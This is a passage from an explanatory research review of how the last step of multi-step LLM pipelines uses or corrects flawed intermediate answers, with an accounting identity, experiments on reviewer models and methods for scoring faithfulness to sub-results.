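The last column, which Jaiswal and colleagues treat as a count of "blind obedience", overstates how often models obeyed the wrong instruction. The right instruction contains the correct diagnosis, so a model could ignore the wrong instruction and still fail because it can't find the bug alone. Comparing the wrong instruction with no instruction is fairer. By that standard, the wrong instruction harmed the three open-weight models, which fixed fewer programs with it than without one. All five models also fixed more than half of the programs despite the wrong instruction, usually by repairing a bug that the instruction hadn't mentioned.

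Jaiswal and colleagues separately asked the models whether the wrong instruction identified the real cause, and the models mostly answered that it didn't. The paper concludes that models recognise a wrong instruction and follow it anyway. However, the separate question told the models to check the instruction, while the repair prompt only told them to act. Similarly, a synthesis step might detect the wrong pen count if asked about it, but multiply by 86 if asked only for the total.

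The next experiment used programs that failed more tests after the first wrong instruction than before it. In each of up to five more rounds, GPT-5.1 Codex wrote a new wrong instruction based on the current code, and the model being tested received it along with a test the program was failing. Models were no more likely to recover in later rounds than in earlier ones. When the models were then allowed to repair the programs without instructions, most of the damaged programs still failed.

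This doesn't show that the models obeyed in every round, because the experiment counted a run as obedient if the program still failed any test at the end or if the model ran out of output space. In one "obedient" run, Qwen3-Coder was told twice to change a loop and left the code unchanged both times. Earlier in that run, it had followed an instruction to delete a special case, which happened to raise the number of passed tests from 25 to 90 out of 103. Measuring obedience requires checking whether the model made the requested change, since a test can fail for other reasons.

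### Good and bad guidance without a rule

In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models with both good and bad guidance, because a model that rejects all guidance would do well on a test with only bad guidance. Another model wrote the guidance, a list of eight steps for solving the task. In the bad lists, the first four steps were harmless preparation, the fifth contained a plausible mistake, and the rest built on that mistake. The tested model saw the steps without any label or hint that they might be wrong.

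On 30 maths problems, three recent models got these shares right:

| Model | No steps | Good steps | Bad steps | Four good steps only | Four good steps, then four bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76.7% | 83.3% | 33.3% | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.7% | 80.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% | 83.3% | 56.7% |

Bad steps lowered Gemini's and GLM's scores by 40 points or more but DeepSeek's by only 10, although all three scored about the same on the problems without guidance. The models were also tested on programming, web search and office software. Bad steps lowered the score in all 12 combinations of model and test, while good steps raised it in 8. Each test had only 30 tasks, so many of the smaller differences amount to one or two tasks.

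Wang and colleagues also tried to teach models to resist bad guidance. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems that came with bad steps and a correct solution. On 30 competition problems, the drop in score caused by bad steps shrank from 20 points to 6.7. But good steps, which had raised the model's score from 66.7% to 80.0% before training, lowered it from 73.3% to 70.0% afterwards. Further training that rewarded only correct answers made good steps helpful again, but the drop caused by bad steps grew to 16.7 points.

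One problem included a faulty step that closely resembled a bad sub-answer. The task was to count the rearrangements of six numbers that restore the original order when applied six times. The first steps stated this correctly, but a later step counted only those that need all six applications, leaving out those that restore the order after one, two or three. The untrained model identified the inconsistency but followed the bad step anyway. It solved the problem in 1 of 16 attempts, compared with 8 after the first stage of training and all 16 after the second.

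Another test replaced the steps with a short note about past events, which is closer to a sub-answer, and gave Qwen3.5-9B an archive to check it against. The model answered 95.6% of questions correctly with a correct note, but only 10.0% when the note contained one false detail. In about a third of the runs with a false note, it didn't open the archive, and it never answered correctly in those runs. With the archive and no note, it got only 21.1% right, so checking was difficult even when it tried. Training on bad shopping steps raised accuracy with false notes only to 14.4%.

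### Comparing the rules on natural errors

None of these four papers uses the same set of natural errors to compare prompts that forbid correction, prompts that permit it and prompts that don't mention it. Somov and colleagues compare an instruction to follow the sub-answers with no instruction, but their main test uses edited results. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues use natural errors but always permit correction. The other two papers include no rule for handling a conflict.

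The closest evidence comes from Somov and colleagues' runs before they edited the checklists, when the only mistakes in each checklist were the model's own. Averaged over the 12 models, decisions matched the RiceChem checklist 63% of the time with the standard prompt and 61% with the strongest. On AVeriTeC, the average was 72% with both prompts, excluding the largest model, which almost stopped giving usable verdicts. These averages combine right and wrong checklists, so the instruction could have made models follow wrong checklists more often while disrupting their answers in other cases.

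The strongest prompt comes closer than any other in the four papers to telling a model to trust a supplied document over its own knowledge. But the AVeriTeC prompts also contained explanations of the evidence, so a model that rejected the edited checklist may have trusted those explanations instead of its own knowledge.

To compare the rules directly, a study would save one set of sub-answers, including the natural errors, and run the synthesis step on it three times, changing only the rule. It should include items whose sub-answers are all right, because a model allowed to make corrections might change some of those too.

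### What each wording leaves open

Two prompts that both seem to forbid correction can allow different answers. For instance, "Do not correct the sub-answers" doesn't require the model to use them. The model could leave the sub-answer of 86 unchanged, answer the original question and return $216 without breaking the rule.

| Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "Use these values" | Whether the model may add a corrected total after $193.50, and what to do if a value is missing |
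| "Do not correct the sub-answers" | Whether the model may ignore them and re-solve the problem |
| "If the sub-answers contradict the question, follow the sub-answers" | What to do if a sub-answer contradicts only general knowledge, such as a price of −$2 |
| "These sub-answers were selected for accuracy, so defer to them" | What to do if the model can see that one is wrong |
| "You can fix mistakes" | Whether the model has to look for mistakes, report its changes or keep the other sub-answers |

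A developer who wants the implied answer could close most of these gaps with a longer instruction: "Calculate the total from the sub-answers below, even if one looks wrong. Do not answer the original question separately. If a sub-answer looks wrong, name it under 'concerns' and leave the total unchanged. If a sub-answer is missing, write 'missing' instead of a total."

Unlike the repair prompts in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, the line for concerns prompts the model to check the sub-answers. The option to write "missing" matters because, in Kwon's experiments, models that had declined to answer began repeating an old wrong total once the format required a number. None of the four papers tests this combination. Since the same sentences helped Qwen-3 8B and hurt Llama-3.1 8B on the same grading task, a developer would need to test the combination on the model that will run the synthesis step.

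## Why does a ban on correction change measured accuracy?

An instruction that bans correction can raise or lower a pipeline's score by several points, even if every sub-answer stays the same. Sorting the test questions by what happened on each one shows where the change comes from.

Let *p* be the share of questions on which every sub-answer is right, and let *q* be the final accuracy on those questions. They add *p* × *q* to the overall accuracy. *q* falls below 1 when the synthesis step makes an error or overrides a correct sub-answer, or when the decomposition was bad.

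The remaining 1 − *p* of the questions have at least one wrong sub-answer. On a share *f* of them, the follow rate, the final answer equals the implied answer. Let *m* be the accuracy when that happens. It is above zero only if some errors are masked or cancel out. On the other 1 − *f*, the final answer is something else, and *c* is the accuracy there. Adding everything up gives the overall accuracy *A*:

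*A* = *p*·*q* + (1 − *p*)·[*f*·*m* + (1 − *f*)·*c*]

This is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any run where all five quantities are measured. Unlike the *pⁿ* rule, it doesn't assume that errors are independent.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler version for models that review their own answers, splitting the questions only by whether the first answer was right. Splitting the rest by *f* shows what a ban does, because a ban is an attempt to set *f* to 1.

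### When freedom helps and when it hurts

Suppose all sub-answers are correct for 70% of questions (*p* = 0.7), the last step answers 95% of those questions correctly (*q* = 0.95), and no errors are masked (*m* = 0). If the model obeys the ban, every question with a wrong sub-answer gets a wrong final answer, so accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 = 66.5%.

Without the ban, the model follows the flawed sub-answers 40% of the time (*f* = 0.4) and is right 60% of the time when it departs from them (*c* = 0.6). This raises accuracy by 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) × 0.6 = 10.8 points, to 77.3%.

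The result reverses if the sub-answers are better and the last model is worse at repairing them. Let *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.3, with *m* and *f* as before. Suppose also that a model allowed to make corrections wrongly changes some correct sub-answers, so *q* drops from 0.95 to 0.85.

| Hypothetical case | *p* | *q* | *f* | *c* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More flawed sub-answers, ban obeyed | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1 | none | 66.5% |
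| More flawed sub-answers, free synthesis | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 77.3% |
| Fewer flawed sub-answers, ban obeyed | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | none | 85.5% |
| Fewer flawed sub-answers, free synthesis | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 78.3% |

If *m* is the same in both conditions, the advantage of free synthesis over an obeyed ban is

*p*·(*q*free − *q*ban) + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *f*)·(*c* − *m*)

With *p* = 0.7, *q* could fall by about 15 points before free synthesis lost its advantage over the ban. With *p* = 0.9 and the weaker repairs, a fall of 2 points is enough to cancel that advantage. Masking also shrinks the difference. If half of the followed answers in the first case came out right anyway (*m* = 0.5), the ban would score 81.5% and free synthesis 83.3%.

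Real models sometimes spoil enough right answers to lower accuracy. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again with a worked solution from Mistral in the prompt. The second attempt fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models switched roles, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

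The more answers are right to begin with, the harder it is for an extra step to raise accuracy. Reitich calculates that if 75% are right at the start, a step must fix wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils right ones just to keep accuracy the same. At 95%, it must fix them at 19 times that rate.

The overall score doesn't show how often a model fixes wrong answers or how often it spoils right ones. For example, Reitich re-examines an older experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school maths problems and went from 191 right to 183. It may have fixed none of its nine mistakes and spoiled eight right answers, or fixed all nine and spoiled 17. Anyone comparing a run that bans correction with one that allows it has the same problem unless they record the outcome of each question.

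### The other terms move too

Measuring *m* and *c* once and then setting *f* to 1 can give a badly wrong estimate of a ban's effect. Both are averages over the questions in each group, and the ban changes which questions are in each group.

Suppose 20 of 100 questions with flawed sub-answers are masked. If the last step obeys the ban, *f* = 1 and *m* = 0.2. If it instead ignores the sub-answers and solves 60 of the 100 questions from scratch, including 12 of the masked ones, those 12 answers still count as followed because they equal the implied answers. If none of its wrong answers matches the implied one, then *f* = 0.12, *m* = 1 and *c* = 48/88 ≈ 0.55. So *m* rises from 0.2 to 1 even though the questions and sub-answers are the same.

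Prompt wording also changes how a model treats right and wrong answers. Yang and colleagues used three different prompts to have Llama3-8B-Instruct review its answers to yes/no questions. About 62% of its first answers were right.

| Review prompt | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the question again | 86.0% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
| Stresses confidence in right answers | 96.1% | 8.9% | 63.2% |
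| Tells the model to look for errors | 54.6% | 62.3% | 57.5% |

The prompt that produced the most repairs gave the lowest accuracy. (The last two accuracies can be calculated from the other columns.) On the other two benchmarks in this comparison, the prompt to look for errors also fixed more wrong answers but changed more right answers to wrong ones.

The strongest prompt that Somov and colleagues tried also raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others, even before they edited anything. Qwen-3 8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 34% at grading and fell from 63% to 39% at fact-checking. Llama-3.1 8B's stayed at 17% at grading and fell from 46% to 28% on statements about tables. These changes don't isolate the accuracy lost by using flawed sub-answers, because the prompt also affected the intermediate results and so could have changed *p*.

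Running every rule on the same saved sub-answers keeps *p* constant, but an experimenter still has to measure *q*, *m* and *c* again under each rule. They also have to measure *f* each time, because models often disobey such instructions.

### What does the extra accuracy consist of?

In the first hypothetical case, free synthesis gained 10.8 points. The gain might have come from the last step repairing sub-answers or re-solving the questions. If it re-solved the questions, the earlier steps contributed nothing to those answers.

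Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. They studied a two-step pipeline in which one model, the generator, drafts an answer to the whole question and another, the reviewer, reads the draft and gives its own best answer. They measured accuracy in four conditions:

- **Draft alone.** The generator answers the question, and nobody reviews it.
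- **Real draft.** The reviewer gets the question and the generator's draft, with a request to find errors and improve the answer.
- **Question only.** The reviewer answers the question directly, using the generator's original prompt.
- **Empty draft.** The reviewer gets the same review prompt as with a real draft, but the draft has no useful content. For multiple-choice questions, it consists of two generic sentences and an arbitrary letter. For programming problems, it is a Python stub that does nothing.

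The total gain from reviewing is the accuracy with the real draft minus the accuracy of the draft alone. It splits exactly into three parts:

- **Re-solving effect** = question only − draft alone. This is how much better the reviewer is than the generator at simply answering the question.
- **Scaffold effect** = empty draft − question only. This is what the review prompt and the shape of a draft add.
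- **Content effect** = real draft − empty draft. This is what the generator's actual work adds.

Ning and colleagues used two pairs of models, in which the stronger model reviewed the weaker one's drafts. In pair 1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote the drafts and GPT-5-mini reviewed them. In pair 2, GPT-4o-mini wrote them and Gemini 3 Flash reviewed them. The questions came from GPQA Diamond (198 hard science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, 451 expert-level questions from many fields) and LiveCodeBench (1,054 competitive programming problems). The table gives accuracies in per cent and effects in percentage points.

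| Benchmark and pair | Draft alone | Question only | Empty draft | Real draft | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pair 1 | 61.6 | 76.3 | 74.7 | 79.3 | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GPQA, pair 2 | 33.3 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 87.4 | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| HLE, pair 1 | 12.6 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 20.2 | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| HLE, pair 2 | 11.3 | 41.7 | 39.9 | 37.5 | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
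| LiveCodeBench, pair 1 | 50.6 | 61.1 | 87.0 | 83.9 | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 2 | 28.5 | 43.1 | 86.0 | 78.1 | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |

On both multiple-choice benchmarks, nearly all of the gain from review came from using a better model, and the content and scaffold effects were too small to distinguish from zero. In pair 2 on GPQA, for example, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 87.4% when Gemini reviewed GPT-4o-mini's drafts, but Gemini scored 89.9% without seeing a draft.

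Ning and colleagues also published how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurred, so readers can examine the repairs directly. The last column counts the repaired questions that the reviewer also got right when it saw only the question.

| Benchmark and pair | Right drafts kept right | Wrong drafts repaired | Repaired, and also solved from the question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pair 1 | 106 of 122 | 51 of 76 | 38 |
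| GPQA, pair 2 | 63 of 66 | 110 of 132 | 105 |
| HLE, pair 1 | 20 of 57 | 71 of 394 | 44 |
| HLE, pair 2 | 29 of 51 | 140 of 400 | 119 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 1 | 516 of 533 | 368 of 521 | 270 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 2 | 296 of 300 | 527 of 754 | 232 |

On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash could solve 105 of its 110 "repaired" questions without the draft. Freedom to change drafts can introduce many errors even when it raises accuracy overall. In the HLE row for pair 1, GPT-5-mini repaired 71 wrong drafts but replaced 37 of the 57 right ones with wrong answers. If we treat each draft as a single sub-answer, then *p* = 57/451 = 0.126, *q* = 20/57 = 0.351, and accuracy on the wrong drafts is 71/394 = 0.180. The identity gives 0.126 × 0.351 + 0.874 × 0.180 ≈ 20.2%, which is the measured score. A reviewer that returned every draft unchanged would have scored 12.6%.

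### Why code was different

On the programming problems, the scaffold had the largest effect. GPT-5-mini solved 61.1% when given only the question and 87.0% when the review prompt included a stub with no solution in it. Ning and colleagues suggest that seeing something in the form of code leads the model to finish a complete program and handle input and output properly. They tested whether the function's name in the stub provided a hint, but a generic stub without the name did almost as well (86.4% for pair 1, and 85.1% compared with 86.0% for pair 2).

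The scaffold condition rewords the request and adds the stub, so we can't tell which change matters more. But neither contains any of the generator's work. The reviewer still has to solve the problem itself, so for our purposes the scaffold gain is also re-solving, under a prompt that suits the task better. The last column of the table above is low for code because the question-only prompt understates what these reviewers can do alone. Of the 527 programs that Gemini repaired, it also got 483 right with the empty stub.

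Replacing the stub with the weaker model's draft program lowered accuracy by 3.1 points for pair 1 and 7.9 points for pair 2, and both drops are statistically significant. For pair 1, the drop grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 3.4 on medium ones and 5.1 on hard ones. In the example Ning and colleagues describe, the reviewer kept the draft's fragile way of reading the input when it could have written a sounder program from scratch.

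Reitich found similar damage with weaker models. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when the prompt contained only the task and the program, and 100 when the prompt also included material from Mistral.

### When the earlier model is the stronger one

Then Ning and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the stronger model wrote the drafts and the weaker one reviewed them.

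| Benchmark and pair, roles swapped | Draft alone | Question only | Real draft | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pair 1 | 77.3 | 62.6 | 72.2 | −14.6 | −5.1 | +14.6 |
| GPQA, pair 2 | 89.9 | 34.3 | 57.6 | −55.6 | −3.5 | +26.8 |
| HLE, pair 1 | 18.0 | 14.2 | 16.4 | −3.8 | −0.7 | +2.9 |
| HLE, pair 2 | 41.7 | 11.1 | 22.0 | −30.6 | −1.1 | +12.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 1 | 59.5 | 52.2 | 64.6 | −7.3 | +9.2 | +3.2 |
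| LiveCodeBench, pair 2 | 43.7 | 28.2 | 51.6 | −15.6 | −1.7 | +25.1 |

The content effect is now positive in every row and significant in all but HLE, pair 1, where the drafts were right only 18% of the time. A good draft helps a reviewer that couldn't have written it. The effect may be slightly inflated on multiple-choice questions, because the empty draft contains an arbitrary letter that could mislead a weak reviewer. For pair 1 on GPQA, the real drafts added 14.6 points compared with the empty draft, but 9.6 compared with the question alone.

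Still, on GPQA and HLE the pipeline would have been more accurate without its reviewer. Given a set of drafts that were 89.9% correct, GPT-4o-mini produced answers that were 57.6% correct.

A sub-answer isn't a draft of the whole answer, so these percentages don't carry over directly. For instance, when a search tool supplies a fact that the last model doesn't know, the content effect could be large however strong that model is. But a developer can run the same controls. In the pens example, the last step would answer once from the question alone, once from the question plus a form with the count and price left blank, and once from the question plus the real sub-answers. Bu and colleagues ran a related control by replacing a faulty message with an uninformative line.

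### What each score measures

If the model obeys the ban, *f* = 1 and the identity simplifies to *A* = *p*·*q* + (1 − *p*)·*m*. The term *c*, which reflects the last model's ability to answer the original question by itself, drops out. Accuracy then depends on the quality of the decomposition and its sub-answers, how well the last step combines them, and some luck from masking. Under free synthesis, the score mixes these factors with the last model's own ability.

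This matters when someone uses the score to decide what to improve. In the first hypothetical case, if better search raises *p* from 0.7 to 0.8, the score rises by 9.5 points under the ban (from 66.5% to 76.0%) but only 5.9 points under free synthesis (from 77.3% to 83.2%), because the last step was already answering some of those questions correctly. If the developer instead installs a last model that is better at solving the problem alone, raising *c* from 0.6 to 0.8, the free score rises by 3.6 points and the score under the ban doesn't change. If the last model ignored the sub-answers completely, even perfect sub-answers would leave the free score unchanged.

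The re-grounded pipelines that Bu and colleagues ran without an injected error come close to this. On three of their four models, the score was statistically indistinguishable from that of a single direct call, so it mostly reflected how well the model does without a pipeline.

Tests of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search step finds, have the same problem. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) points out that a RAG system can answer from the model's own knowledge and still score as correct, so a benchmark that doesn't control for this measures the underlying model instead of the retrieval product. It recommends including questions whose answers are verifiably absent from the documents, because any answer to them, even a right one, must come from outside the documents. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) proposes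 comparing accuracy with no documents and accuracy with only the correct ones. For a synthesis step, the question-only condition similarly measures how often the model answers correctly without the intermediate answers.

### Would anyone deploy the banned version?

One objection is that a pipeline that must repeat mistakes it could have corrected is artificial, so its accuracy may not be worth reporting. A developer who wants right answers will let the last step fix a wrong sub-answer if it can.

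Developers deploy systems with restrictions similar to a ban on correction. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* includes a prompt that tells a "strictly grounded" assistant to rely only on facts in the supplied context, not on its own knowledge or common sense. The guide recommends this when the context isn't grounded in real-world information and the model might otherwise revert to what it learned in training. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* also suggests telling Claude to use only the provided documents and not its general knowledge. These prompts concern documents and are mainly meant to stop a model from inventing things. But if a document is wrong, the model has to use the error rather than correct it, as it would under a ban on correction.

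Other pipelines restrict correction without instructing the model to avoid it. Bu and colleagues note in *The Decomposition Tax* that a limited context budget or a boundary between roles may let only one message pass from one stage to the next, so the last step may never see the original question.

The objection is right that if the deployed pipeline will be free to correct, the free score better predicts how often its users get a right answer, and the banned score could be too low by ten points or more. The banned score measures how good the sub-answers and their combination are when the final step can't correct errors. The free score can't measure this because, as *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) notes about RAG, the final answer alone doesn't show whether it came from the supplied context or the model's own knowledge.

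A ban on correction is sometimes the more accurate choice. Returning Gemini 3 Flash's drafts unchanged would have scored 32 points higher on GPQA and 20 points higher on HLE than using GPT-4o-mini's reviews of them. A pipeline with strong specialist steps and a cheaper, weaker model for the last step has the same structure. On LiveCodeBench, though, the weaker reviewers improved the drafts by 5 points in one pair and 8 in the other, and a ban would have prevented those gains.

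## How should faithfulness to sub-results be scored?

To score faithfulness, compare each final answer with both the true answer and the implied answer. If code can compute the implied answer, most of the work is automatic:

1. For every question, save the sub-questions, the sub-answers, the exact prompt for the synthesis step and its full output.
2. Run the saved sub-answers through a program to get the implied answer.
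3. Mark each sub-answer right or wrong, then run the right values through the same program. If the result isn't the true answer, the decomposition was bad, and the item goes in a separate group.
4. Extract the final answer and compare it with the true answer and the implied answer. Decide beforehand how much rounding to accept and how to treat an output that gives two totals.
5. Put the item in one of the classes below.

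The table gives an example of each class using the pens, where the true total is $216. The last column gives invented counts for 1,000 questions under free synthesis.

| Class | Sub-answers | Final answer | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct synthesis | 96 pens, $2.25 | $216 | 665 |
| Synthesis error on right sub-answers | 96 pens, $2.25 | $206 | 35 |
| Followed | 86 pens, $2.25 | $193.50 | 120 |
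| Silently corrected | 86 pens, $2.25 | $216, with no comment on the count | 90 |
| Openly corrected | 86 pens, $2.25 | $216, with a note that replaces 86 by 96 | 18 |
| Departed and wrong | 86 pens, $2.25 | $190 | 72 |

The final answer is right on 665 + 90 + 18 = 773 questions, so accuracy is 77.3%. But of the 300 questions with a wrong sub-answer, the last step followed the sub-answers on only 120, a follow rate of 40%. (These are the rates from the free-synthesis example used earlier for the accounting identity.)

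A different pipeline could have the same accuracy. Suppose all sub-answers are right on 800 of 1,000 questions, and 760 of those end with a correct final answer. On the other 200, the last step follows the flawed sub-answers 187 times and corrects them 13 times. Accuracy is again 77.3%, but the follow rate is 93.5%. If someone edits a sub-answer in this second pipeline, the final answer will probably change accordingly, which is much less likely in the first.

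Some of the 72 answers in the last row may be failed attempts to use the sub-answers. A step that multiplies 86 by $2.25 and gets $183.50 has used the sub-answers, but its answer matches neither total. The last step made mistakes on 5% of the questions with right sub-answers. If it makes mistakes equally often when it uses wrong ones, it tried to use them about 126 times and made a mistake in about 6 of those, which would still leave most of the 72 unexplained.

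### Which items can show following?

A scorer can tell whether the last step followed its sub-answers only on items where those sub-answers imply a wrong final answer. On other items, a last step that ignores the sub-answers and solves the question correctly gives the same answer as one that follows them.

The score excludes the 700 questions with right sub-answers. Including them would make the pipeline look much more faithful, because the final answer matches the implied answer on 665 of them, compared with 120 of the other 300. The combined total would be 785 matches in 1,000 questions.

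The follow rate must also exclude questions with masked errors. Suppose the test also contained 100 such questions, such as whether the total exceeds $150, and the last step answered 90 of them correctly. Counting those 90 as followed would raise the follow rate from 40% to 52.5% (210 of 400) without any new evidence of following. Masked items still count towards accuracy, and their number is worth reporting.

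This can leave few items to score. If the model follows the sub-answers on 120 of 300 items, the 95% confidence interval for the follow rate runs from about 35% to 46%. If it follows them on 12 of 30, the interval runs from about 25% to 58%. A pipeline with very good sub-answers therefore needs a large test set or injected errors. The program can check that each injected error changes the implied answer. Follow rates for injected and natural errors should be reported separately, since a model may notice one kind more easily.

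### Credit for a right step from a wrong number

In a longer pipeline, one early mistake can make every later result wrong. If a ten-step pipeline makes a mistake at step 2 and carries out every other step correctly, comparing each step with the true values gives it a score of 1 out of 10. A developer looking for faulty steps would want a score of 9 out of 10, with the one failure at step 2.

Exam boards face the same problem with students. In the *GCSE Physics 8463/1F Paper 1 Foundation Tier Mark scheme* (2022) from AQA, an English exam board, the answer to one part of a question is 13.5 joules, and the next part multiplies it by 40 to get 540. Examiners also accept the student's own earlier answer multiplied by 40, so a student who wrote 15 can earn the mark with 600, the answer implied by their earlier result.

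The scheme lists 540 as the expected answer, so a student who wrote 15 and then 540 would apparently get the mark as well. That may be reasonable in an exam, but a faithfulness score has to distinguish this student from the one who wrote 600, because only the second used the earlier result. AQA is stricter within a single calculation and does not give full marks for a correct final answer from incorrect working.

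The Scottish Qualifications Authority's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024) tells markers to keep marking after an error. They use an ordinary tick for correct working and a "cross-tick" for working that earns a follow-through mark, so the record shows which marks depend on an earlier mistake. They may give follow-through marks only if the remaining work is about as difficult as it would have been without the error. A pipeline scorer could use the same condition. If a pipeline misses the discount, the last step multiplies by $3 instead of $2.25, and getting this easier multiplication right is weaker evidence that the step can combine sub-answers.

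Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, turn this kind of marking into two scores. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to solve equations by naming one operation at a time, such as "subtract 4 from both sides". At regular intervals, the model also wrote out the current equation, and a program checked it in two ways:

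- It is correct on the **anchored** score if it follows from the last equation the model wrote and the operations since then.
- It is correct on the **cumulative** score if it follows from the original equation and all the operations so far, whatever the model wrote in between.

For example, suppose the problem is 3*x* + 4 = 19, and the model subtracts 4 and then divides by 3.

| After subtracting 4 | After dividing by 3 | Anchored | Cumulative | What happened at the division |
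|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3*x* = 15 | *x* = 5 | Right | Right | No error |
| 3*x* = 15 | *x* = 6 | Wrong | Wrong | A new error |
| 3*x* = 16 | *x* = 16/3 | Right | Wrong | The model carried the error forward ("drift") |
| 3*x* = 16 | *x* = 5 | Wrong | Right | The model recovered |

Nadgir and colleagues compare average cumulative accuracy with average anchored accuracy. If cumulative accuracy is higher, the model tends to recover, and if anchored accuracy is higher, it tends to drift. The difference between the averages is the share of recoveries minus the share of drifts, so a model that does each 20% of the time scores zero, just like a model that does neither. Reporting the two shares separately is safer.

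Under the anchored score, a synthesis step's answer is right if it equals the implied answer. If the decomposition is sound, the cumulative score corresponds to checking the step's answer against the true answer. The "followed" class then matches drift, and the two "corrected" classes match recovery.

In these experiments, recovery went with lower accuracy. Models that wrote the equation after every operation tended to carry errors forward, but they solved 97.3% of the problems. As the equations became less frequent, models became more likely to recover than to drift, and accuracy fell. A model trained to write only the operations solved 58.7%, about the same as a model trained to answer without any working (56.4%). Nadgir and colleagues conclude that models with few or no written equations rely on patterns in the whole problem instead of working from one step to the next. Their recoveries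 look more like solving the problem again than repairing a flawed intermediate answer.

Following each step closely also had a drawback when the working was disrupted. The experimenters randomly replaced operations with others that left the solution unchanged but had to be undone. When each step had a 30% chance of replacement, the model that wrote every equation gave only 190 right answers, compared with 428 for the model that wrote none.

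When the model wrote no equations, 16.6% of its right answers had wrong working without interference and up to 35% did with it, compared with at most 3% for the model that wrote every equation. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), 82.3% of correct final answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a problem size absent from the training data, had at least one error in the working. The paper also sorts individual steps into similar classes: a "local error" is a new mistake, a "propagation error" is a sound calculation from wrong inputs, and a "restoration error" is a right value from a wrong calculation.

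### Replacing the sub-answers with true ones

Oracle substitution measures how much accuracy a pipeline loses because of its wrong sub-answers. The experimenter replaces every sub-answer with the true one, reruns the last step and compares the scores.

In the 1,000-question example, suppose that replacing the flawed sub-answers with true ones raises the last step's accuracy on those questions to 95%, the same as on the others. Overall accuracy then rises from 77.3% to 95.0%, a gap of 17.7 points. If the last step were told not to correct sub-answers and obeyed, the same sub-answers would give a gap of 28.5 points. A small gap can therefore mean either that the sub-answers are good or that the last step doesn't depend on them.

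*MSP-LLM* (Noh, Na et al., 2026) applies oracle substitution to a pipeline that plans how to make inorganic materials. One fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B model predicts the starting materials, called precursors, and another predicts the sequence of operations. For one oxide of lanthanum, calcium and manganese, the precursors are calcium carbonate, lanthanum oxide and manganese dioxide, and a plausible sequence is mixing, heating, mixing, shaping and sintering.

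The test covered 1,072 cases with materials that did not appear in training. A plan counted as right only if the precursors matched the published recipe and one of ten proposed sequences exactly matched the recipe's operations. The pipeline got 23.2% of the plans right, and 31.8% when it was given the true precursors.

Noh and colleagues also sorted the pipeline's results into four cases. The last column shows how the 1,000 invented questions would fall into the same cases, with sub-answers replacing precursors and the final answer replacing operations.

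| Precursors | Operations | MSP-LLM items | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 249 | 23.2% | 665 |
| Right | Wrong | 534 | 49.8% | 35 |
| Wrong | Right | 89 | 8.3% | 108 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 200 | 18.7% | 192 |

They conclude that predicting the operations is the main bottleneck, since it failed in nearly half of all cases even with correct precursors. They attribute the 8.6-point gap between the two runs to wrong precursors.

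However, nearly all of that gap comes from the 89 plans that had the right operations but counted as failures because their precursors were wrong. In the oracle run, the precursors are right by construction, so those plans can pass. Hardly any of the gap seems to come from wrong precursors leading to wrong operations, since the operations were right in 249 + 89 = 338 cases (31.5%) with the predicted precursors and in 31.8% with the true ones.

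The operations model was also about as accurate with wrong precursors (89 of 289, or 31%) as with right ones (249 of 783, or 32%). Its output may have depended little on the exact precursors, or the wrong precursors may often have required the same operations as the right ones. To measure how errors spread, an experimenter should score the same output in both runs, in this case the operations alone.

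The four-case table can't show whether the model followed the sub-answers because it doesn't include the implied answer. In the invented example, its last row combines the 120 questions where the model followed the flawed sub-answers with the 72 where it departed from them and was still wrong. The third row would also mix corrections with masked errors if there were any. The four cases are a useful first check when the implied answer is unavailable, but they don't give a follow rate.

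### When code can't compute the implied answer

The sub-answers don't imply a single answer for a market report, but a scorer can split the report into claims and check each one against the sub-answers. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) uses a similar method to check reasoning against source documents, and its results show how reliable such checks are.

Ten models answered questions using supplied passages and wrote their reasoning in steps. Two of the four question sets required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the other two came from exams that test logical reasoning. A step counted as faithful if each of its claims was directly supported by the passages or was a valid deduction from them.

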